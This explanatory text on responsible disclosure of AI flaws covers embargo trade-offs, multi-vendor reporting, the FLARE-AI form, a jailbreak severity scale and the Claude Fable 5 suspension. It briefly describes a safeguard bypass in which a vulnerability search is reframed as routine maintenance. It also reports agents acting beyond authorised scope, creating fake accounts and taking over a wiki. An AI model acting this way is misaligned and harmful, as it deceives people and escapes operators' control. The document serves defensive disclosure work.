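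For the trust prompt, whether to wait before publishing depends on the vendor's reply. Waiting is better only if the chance of a fix is above 60 per cent, and a finder can't estimate that chance well without asking. This is a good reason to report such a finding privately even if the vendor will probably say that the behaviour is intended. If the embargo were 14 days instead of 60, the chance of a fix would only need to exceed 14 per cent, but the vendor would also be less likely to finish in time.

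The formula simplifies in ways that could change the answer. It assumes that attackers don't already know about the behaviour. If they have found it themselves or read about it in the documentation, A is close to zero and secrecy achieves little. The formula also treats the daily harms as constant, although attackers need time to act on a publication and many users will never see it.

F is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that a fix *before* publication would prevent. If the vendor ignores private reports but acts within days of bad publicity, publishing produces nearly the same fix, and F should be small. Finders can look at how the vendor has responded to earlier publications.

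The formula also adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable. An embargo on a jailbreak finding protects strangers and does little harm to users, while an embargo on a sycophancy finding leaves users exposed to harm so that a company has time to prepare. Someone could reasonably reject the second embargo even if the totals favoured it. Rare catastrophes are also hard to account for, because a tiny chance of enormous harm can determine A, and nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

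Researchers gain credit by publishing, and vendors avoid embarrassment when publication is delayed, so each will tend to choose estimates that suit them. A finder can ask a colleague with no stake in the project to make a separate estimate, and should be wary of any conclusion that a small change in the estimates would reverse.

The formula also doesn't determine how long an embargo should last. Whenever A is larger than U, waiting another day appears better, so a finder who reapplied the formula every day would never publish a jailbreak that the vendor had failed to fix. Vendors who knew this would have little reason to hurry. A fixed limit, such as Transluce's 60 days, gives finders a little less flexibility in each case so that vendors take the next report seriously.

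Finally, a finder can often warn people now and keep the method private, but the formula assumes that the finder must publish everything or nothing. Davies's tests broke every system, so attackers learn very little from an announcement that a particular model has a universal jailbreak. The warning is harder to separate from the method with TrustFall, because a developer who knows which projects to avoid also knows how an attacker would build one.

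## Who else should hear when a finding affects several companies or public safety?

An embargo agreed with one vendor protects only that vendor's users. If other companies' products have the same weakness, the finder has to decide whether to tell those companies and whether to tell anyone in government.

### Why findings spread between companies

Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one general-purpose model is often present in others. Sometimes the same prompt works on several models, and where it doesn't, the method behind it may still work. In February 2026 UK AISI developed a technique that refines a jailbreak using only the answers a model gives to outsiders, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An attacker could try such a technique on any hosted model, so every company that offers one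 had reason to want to know about it.

Companies also build on one another's work. The Cursor code editor, for example, can use Anthropic's Claude, so a problem in Cursor may come from Claude, Cursor's harness, or a shared component such as MCP. Lauren McIlvenny directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that finders often report to a single vendor and don't check whether others share the weakness.

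A finder can do some of this checking by trying the same test on two or three other models. The results show who else needs a report, and whether the first model gives an attacker anything the others don't. Permission to test one company's model doesn't extend to another's, so the finder should read each vendor's rules first. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with weapons, the finder should collect no more harmful output than the reports need.

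### Whom a finder can tell

The most direct option is to write to each vendor separately, so that every company gets evidence about its own product and no third party holds all of it. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The finder should propose the same publication date to every vendor and tell each one that others know, because an early announcement by one company would alert attackers to the flaw in the other companies' products.

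A coordinator such as CERT/CC can do much of the work of notifying those affected. CERT/CC receives reports through an online platform called VINCE. Its staff review each report with the institute's AI security team and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. This is the best route for a weakness in a shared component, where the finder cannot list everyone affected. CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so it is poorly suited to reporting sycophancy.

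AI companies can also share findings with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement routinely to share jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether a report to one member reaches the others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A finder can ask a vendor to pass the report on, but should not assume it will.

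Incident databases mostly serve people who study AI failures. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases of harm that the news media have reported. A database can reveal a pattern across companies, but it cannot fix the problem. Since many of these databases are public, a finder should not send them a working jailbreak that vendors have yet to block.

Government bodies that might listen include UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models and have staff who could reproduce a finding. The US government also opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under an executive order of June 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle collects and checks software vulnerabilities found *with* AI, removes duplicates, and discloses them through VINCE. It would therefore suit a bug that a model discovered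 in a web server, but not a flaw in the model. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group of more than 120 members, published a draft for a confidential exchange called SAFE. Organisations could use it to share details of security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Including near misses would be valuable, because a vendor can insist that a behaviour is intended and still agree that it almost caused damage. But the draft describes a channel for organisations, so it may leave out researchers working alone.

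### FLARE-AI

The FLARE-AI reporting form, whose definitions of flaw and hazard appear at the start of this subject, is meant to replace many of these separate reports with one. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, mostly in mid-2025.

| System | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication | Number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
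| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI content reports | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | Yes | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | No | No | Yes | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
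| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD framework | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears retaliation. Nine offer a route to publication and eight coordinate with other organisations. Some of the vendors' forms may have changed since the survey, and OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

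Reporting systems differ widely, as the length of their forms shows, but a short form is not necessarily worse. MITRE, a US non-profit, asks for 53 pieces of information on attacks against AI systems, which would deter a casual reporter. OpenAI's seven-field security form takes minutes, but its staff may have to write back for details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, because local law can matter. Most forms ask only for the model. Recipients also said they rank reports partly by whether the finder has published or soon will, yet only CERT/CC and Google ask about this. A finder should include all of this information even if the form doesn't ask for it.

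Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities, coordinators and bounty platforms. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted detail, so the team made six fields compulsory and added optional ones, up to 30 in all, that appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. Academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy can seem minor for one person and still be serious across millions, so the form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

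The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types:

| | Someone could misuse it | No one could misuse it |
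|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

A finder would use the form to report TrustFall as a vulnerability and sycophancy as a hazard, or as an incident if they knew it had hurt someone. Neither classification depends on what the vendor intended, so the form is unusually well suited to findings that vendors call "by design". The form also suggests which vendor policies the behaviour may violate.

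FLARE-AI then produces a report that software can convert into the formats different recipients use. It suggests recipients based on the finder's answers, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a vulnerability, or an incident database for harm that has already happened. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it without FLARE-AI keeping a copy. The download option is sensible because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. A finder reporting a dangerous jailbreak should still check the suggested list and remove any recipient that does not need to know the method.

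Longpre and colleagues worked with CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face on distributing reports from FLARE-AI. They say several of the organisations that helped design the system have committed to connect to it. The link to CERT/CC is the best documented, because a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon connected FLARE-AI to VINCE. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports they receive.

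At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu and colleagues gave no figures on use and left its effect on the number and speed of reports to future research. Public use could also bring new problems. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) introduced the site to general readers as a place to report a chatbot that leaks personal information or writes malware, and security researchers had already warned the team that near-identical reports could flood it. For now, finders can use FLARE-AI to prepare a good report, but should confirm with each vendor that it arrived.

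### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days a report about the model reached the US government. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

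On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon shared a report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

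The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often clashed with Anthropic, wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Soon after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone.

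The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How serious was the bypass?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

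Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique only got past blocks within this margin, so the researchers did bypass a safeguard, but an attacker would have gained nothing.

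Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it compared, so anyone with the Amazon paper could repeat the test. The comparison is weaker evidence of what a more persistent attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Officials seem to have worried about that, since one told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners opposed the controls. Their opposition is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris says the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not yet read the paper.

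Moussouris argued that nobody could stop this behaviour without making the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, which is the kind of drawback Moussouris predicted.

### A finding without a neutral judge

Amazon told the vendor first, and a company that believes a finding threatens national security has good reason to tell the government as well. But the finding reached the government through a phone call between an executive and a cabinet secretary, neither of whom was likely to reproduce it. CNAS criticises the lack of any standing process for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The government restricted the model within about a day of hearing of the bypass, and the severity of the bypass was still in dispute two weeks later.

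CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, rate their severity and decide what the public can safely learn. The government would then match its response to the rating, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. This would have been a great improvement in June, but neither body is clearly neutral. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. An assessor outside the government would be more credible to companies and to anyone who suspects that officials are punishing a firm they dislike.

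Influence also affected whose reports got attention. Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapon report to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply, while a bypass that Anthropic considers minor led to two models going offline after a call from Jassy. Finders without such contacts should write to a technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI and include their results on weaker models, so that officials can see what the bypass adds. They should also tell the vendor what they sent and when, so that it can respond to the actual evidence, which Anthropic's source says the company did not have that Friday.

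### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
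| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it private | It is already public |

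The sum of the scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0.

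The rule about zero makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does them little good. But it means that a dispute like the one in June would depend almost entirely on the capability score. Although the scale has made the disagreement clearer, it doesn't establish who should settle it, and Anthropic would still be scoring jailbreaks of its own models.

Like Anthropic's scale, CNAS's proposed ratings measure how broadly a jailbreak works, how dangerous its results are and how easily others can get it. They also cover whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task by an agent, which is useful for models that can carry out an attack over many steps. Anthropic's scale covers only cyber capabilities, so a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons has no equivalent public rating.

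### Why severity changes over time

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

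A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared. Without them, a vendor could cite a low score from December to dismiss a report it received in June, and a finder could rely on a high score that is out of date. A falling score can also justify ending an embargo early, because keeping a jailbreak private protects few people once a freely downloadable model can do the same things.

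By contrast, a technique scores zero on discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it private, but gets the full score once it is public. Publishing the method can therefore raise the level of a jailbreak that still gives attackers something new, and a vendor could fairly cite this when asking for more time.

A jailbreak can score low and still endanger the public. Suppose two companies' models can both be jailbroken to do something dangerous that no other tool can do. If assessors count each model as an existing tool when they score the other, both jailbreaks have no capability gain and neither company has an urgent reason to act. Anthropic's definition includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves unclear whether another company's jailbroken model counts. Assessors could avoid the problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other products do *without* a jailbreak.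 They should also give a jailbreak that works on several models a single score covering all of them.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade each report against a standard rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, the researcher could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the companies. The organisation would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes took.

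The plan has a successful precedent in CERT/CC, and it requires the finding to be graded before anyone calls the government. In the Fable 5 case, officials would have received a tested assessment along with the warning. They would not have had to wait for it, but they would have found it harder to act on a description given over the phone.

The most immediate objection to a clearinghouse is liability. It would hold dated records of known dangers, the kind of record that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect companies of trying to avoid. Companies that fear lawsuits might therefore refuse to join. They face similar questions about Gold Eagle, where Mondaq says the treatment of liability and confidentiality is still developing. To remove this reason for avoiding reports, lawmakers could protect a company from being sued merely for receiving or sharing one, while leaving it liable if it did nothing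 about the danger.

Leaks are a harder problem. FLARE-AI can avoid storing reports because it only passes them on, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks must hold working ones, which would make it an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments. Notifying all the affected companies at once also increases the number of people who could leak a jailbreak. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by sending the full method only to companies whose models it had confirmed were vulnerable, sending governments only a description unless they needed to test the method, and deleting the harmful output after grading. Some risk would remain, but the present system is also risky, since researchers who dislike the companies' terms often post their jailbreaks on X.

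The companies would also pay for the clearinghouse's bounties and help write its rubric. This could give them influence without any bribery, because an organisation that relies on a few large funders has reason to avoid upsetting them. It would help to charge companies a fixed annual fee regardless of how many reports the clearinghouse upheld, to get money from governments or charities, and to let companies comment on the rubric but not approve it. Publishing the grades would let outsiders notice if one funder's jailbreaks were always rated low.

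The published statistics could also mislead because a company that welcomes testers would attract more reports than one that discourages them, and could look less safe as a result. Comparing how quickly companies fix jailbreaks is fairer than comparing how many jailbreaks people find.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed their clearinghouse for jailbreaks, so even if it were well run, it would cover only part of the problem. Someone who showed that five companies' models flatter their users would have to write to all five, or use something as broad as FLARE-AI.

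### What the law requires, and of whom

Companies have the main legal duties to report. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires incident reporting for high-risk AI systems. They also mention the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process, and the NIS 2 Directive, which requires the same of operators of critical infrastructure. In the United States, civilian government agencies and federal IT contractors must have a vulnerability disclosure policy.

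These rules either concern harm that has already happened or require an organisation to be ready to receive reports. They may not require anyone to tell a regulator about a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, or a risky feature that the vendor defends as intended. A finder who thinks a regulator should know will probably have to write to it directly. FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, although some of its recipients can forward reports.

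Companies may also promise more than the law requires. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic promised to notify US government officials when someone identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards for testing. Anyone who reports such a jailbreak to Anthropic should expect US officials to hear about it, and can ask beforehand whether the company will pass on their name.

An outside researcher generally has no matching duty to report and can choose among vendors, coordinators and governments, subject to any agreement they have signed. Child sexual abuse material is an exception to this freedom, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime, even for someone who means to report it. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this. Child-safety experts advised the FLARE-AI team to direct people to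 designated bodies, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A separate report to the developer can say which model produced the material, but must not include the material.

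## What should a defensive publication say and leave out?

Private reports rarely reach users and deployers. A defensive publication is a public account of a finding that helps them protect themselves, whether or not a fix exists. It has to give them enough detail to act on without showing other readers how to carry out an attack.

### Warnings, patents and exploits

"Defensive publication" is a term from patent law. An inventor who doesn't want a patent can publish a description of the invention, which makes it "prior art" and stops anyone else from patenting it. Some people who write about AI agents use the phrase in this sense. dariochang1, in *Compliance Layer Operating System for Autonomous Multi‑Agent Environments*, labels a scheme for governing agents a defensive publication released "solely to establish prior art", and Percival Labs uses "defensive disclosure" in the same way. The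 term is not established in AI safety, where researchers more often write about responsible disclosure or publication norms. A finder who puts "defensive publication" in a title should therefore explain the phrase, or call the document a user warning instead.

An inventor who publishes to block a patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to build it. A finder who publishes to warn users about a behaviour has to explain how to recognise and avoid it, but can often leave out how to produce it.

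A working exploit is code or a prompt that carries out the attack. Publishing one can help defenders test their own systems and can embarrass a slow vendor into acting. But it helps attackers at least as much, and it is of no use to ordinary users.

### When published knowledge helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this problem into separate factors. It followed a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who opposed the delay borrowed arguments from software security, such as that attackers would build their own models anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had adopted that field's conclusions along with its vocabulary.

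The table lists their factors and applies each one to TrustFall, the coding-agent prompt that lets a stranger's project start programs.

| Factor | What to ask | TrustFall |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own knowledge | Would attackers discover it, or learn it from one another, without the publication? | Probably, since attackers have planted similar start-up commands in packages |
| Attackers' ability to use it | Would they read and understand it, and does it contain all they need? | Yes, because the attack takes little skill |
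| Defenders' own knowledge | Did defenders already know about the problem or the remedy? | Anthropic did, but many developers probably did not |
| Defenders' ability to use it | Can they understand the warning and apply it? | Yes, if it names the risky action and the relevant setting |
| Effort on a solution | Will more people work on a defence after publication? | Possibly, if publicity puts pressure on the vendors |
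| Existence of a solution | Could a fairly superficial change remove the weakness, or could someone detect the attack? | Yes, a clearer prompt would help |
| Cost of spreading the solution | Can one party impose it, or must many people act? | Each vendor could update its own product, but until then every developer must take care |

Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what the finder releases. A scientific insight mainly helps capable people, while code and easy tools also help those with little skill. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since knowing how a detector works may let them evade it.

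They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier work has already revealed most of it. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so they suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, did not report its successful jailbreaks to any vendor because the general approaches already appeared in the literature. That is a fair reason to describe the approaches in public but a weaker one for not telling the vendors, who could have learned which of their models had failed.

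Publishing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the weakness and spreads automatically. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

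Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the master key because it exploits social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Automatic detection is of limited help, because attackers can discard any fake that a detector catches and use the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would damage security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security.

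This warning fits some findings about AI products better than others. It was mainly about research that gives people a new ability, such as a fake-news generator. TrustFall is closer to an ordinary software flaw, while a universal jailbreak that helps with weapons is closer to the master key. The paper discusses unintended harm, which would include sycophancy, only in an appendix. Its framework also counts only the security benefits of publication, so it leaves out holding companies to account, which is often the main reason to publish a behavioural flaw. A finder can therefore use the factors without assuming a pessimistic answer.

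### Disagreement about weaknesses that nobody can fix

Later writers have largely accepted that AI differs from software. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that machine learning vulnerabilities are often fundamentally different from those in software. But writers disagree about what to do when there is no patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the lack of a solution weakens the case for publishing, because defenders gain less. Nicholas Carlini, whose team extracted parameters from OpenAI's models, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why I attack*. Carlini argues that the less patchable a vulnerability is, the more a finder should favour going public immediately, since telling a few people who can't fix it achieves nothing. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) applies similar reasoning to planted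 instructions, arguing that blocking one reported prompt gives users an illusion of security because another soon works.

Carlini disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe less than it seems, because they compare publishing with different alternatives. Carlini compares it with telling only the system's owner, while Shevlane and Dafoe compare it with keeping the knowledge from attackers. As with embargoes, the decision depends on whether the people at risk could use the information. Carlini's reasoning holds when planted text can hijack an email assistant, because users who know this can stop giving the assistant access to private mail, but it fails for a jailbreak that helps with weapons.

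The trends shortening embargoes also affect two of the factors, because attackers now need less skill to apply what they read and are more likely to discover it themselves. Digital Today (2026) cites Google's finding that attackers used a vulnerability in LangFlow 20 hours after disclosure, and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than ten hours. The Goldilocks zone has probably moved towards less skilled attackers, who couldn't have discovered the weakness but can now get a model to explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more, and that the answer will probably depend partly on who gets access to models and what funders support.

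### What a useful report contains

A reader first needs to know whether the finding applies to their system. The report should name the product, the model and the exact version, list the settings the finder used, and say whether they are the defaults. It should then explain who has to do what before the behaviour appears.

Test conditions can change what a finding means. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* compares incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026. All three involved agents acting outside their authorised scope during security tests, but the causes differed. UK AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access and switched off the model provider's safeguards against cyberattacks. The agent created fake accounts and tried to trick real people into running malicious code. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing, and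 admitted it could not establish when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. A reader who saw only the agent's actions might wrongly expect the same from the commercial product.

The report should also state how often the behaviour occurs. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, six harmful answers in 200 attempts is a rate of 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. If the finder chose only prompts that had already worked, the rate applies to those prompts and is a poor guide to ordinary use.

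A finder with one striking transcript should warn that it describes an individual instance and is not evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI gave the same warning when it published six accounts of misbehaving models in September 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

A defensive publication should also say whether a real party suffered the harm it describes or a researcher only showed that the harm was possible. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates the two because a list that mixes them produces meaningless totals. Both can justify a warning, but users will want to know which one they are reading about.

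The publication should then list the steps users can take today. Researchers have little incentive to work on these. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack is easier to publish than a defence, because a defence has to withstand every attack its authors try and may still fail against the next one. A finder who recommends a setting should test it and report which attacks still work. If the only effective precaution is to stop using a feature, the finder should say so.

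Finally, the report should give the vendor's answer and a timeline. The finder should quote the vendor's reason, with its date, and separate disputes over facts from disputes over whether the behaviour is acceptable. The timeline should cover the test, the report, each reply, any change and the publication. Johann Rehberger, who found the Claude data leak, includes such notes in his posts, and Willison observes in *The Summer of Johann* that they record when a vendor failed to fix a problem within 90 or 120 days. The Canadian guidance also asks evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. OX Security, for example, had one because it sold a product that detected the pattern it was publicising.

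### What companies leave out

Companies' own disclosures often lack these details. Manifold Security, an AI agent security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026.

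Only 24 per cent of the disclosures, about 14 incidents, fully explained the root cause, and only 12 per cent, about seven, identified the exact model and version. Manifold also counted "core details" of each agent's setup, such as its system prompt and reasoning settings, and found that companies had not fully revealed 92 per cent of them. A deployer needs the version to tell whether its own agent is affected, and the cause to tell whether its own settings would have prevented the incident.

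The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this "might as well be two years", but accepted that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long repairs take. The median leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to announce it.

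These companies are describing their own agents, and they have lawyers, customers and reputations to consider. Outside researchers usually know exactly what they tested, but they can't see a hosted product's system prompt or establish the root cause, so they should say which parts of their explanation are guesses. They can also do better than the ledger's companies by recording the version and settings on the day of the test, which takes little effort.

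OpenAI says no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what companies should keep for investigators. The proposed industry exchange SAFE would also require its members to preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Such records would let an investigator check a short public account later.

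### What to hold back

The Canadian guidance makes maximum transparency the default, so evaluators have to justify each thing they withhold. It distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result with as little risk of misuse as possible. Trusted bodies, such as governments and official evaluators, can receive more under controls. Developers may need the full details, including the vulnerabilities, to improve the model.

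The most obvious thing to leave out is operational detail. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that the industry consortium MLCommons withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and attack settings from its tests of eight models. They ask whether a piece of information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort needed to exploit it. This is a good test, but some details do both. Users need to know which setting exposes them, yet *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) lists configuration flags among the details that could help attackers reproduce a flaw before deployers have patched it. When the behaviour is by design, the finder should usually name the setting, because no patch is coming and changing the setting may be users' only defence.

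Some test prompts should stay private even if they are harmless. Developers may train models on anything public, deliberately or not, and a model trained on a test can pass it without having improved. The Canadian guidance proposes withholding part of every benchmark, but warns that this substantially reduces the risk only if the withheld proportion is large. Transluce withholds some attack text even from the developer for a similar reason.

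The finder should also remove personal data, such as names in a leaked conversation, and any working passwords or keys in screenshots. To show that an assistant leaks emails, the finder can use an invented person on a test account instead of publishing a victim's actual email.

### The pattern or the method

A finder can publish a general pattern, such as "the assistant follows instructions in shared documents", or a method that others can repeat exactly. Failure-First, a small research project, publishes only patterns and withholds working exploits and specific attack prompts. Its policy is to describe "what fails and why, not how to make it fail".

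A pattern is often all that users need, and it stays true when a vendor blocks one version of an attack. But it is harder to check. If other researchers write their own prompts to test it and find nothing, they cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the vendor has changed the model, or their prompts missed the wording that matters. The vendor can dismiss the finding on the same grounds.

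Researchers differ in how much they disclose. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on testing AI systems by attacking them. Some released their full prompts, some deliberately withheld them, and others mentioned the testing without describing the instructions. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) published anonymised results but restricted access to its code and the agents' logs. Others can recalculate its tables but cannot independently rerun the experiment, so they might miss an error in the test itself.

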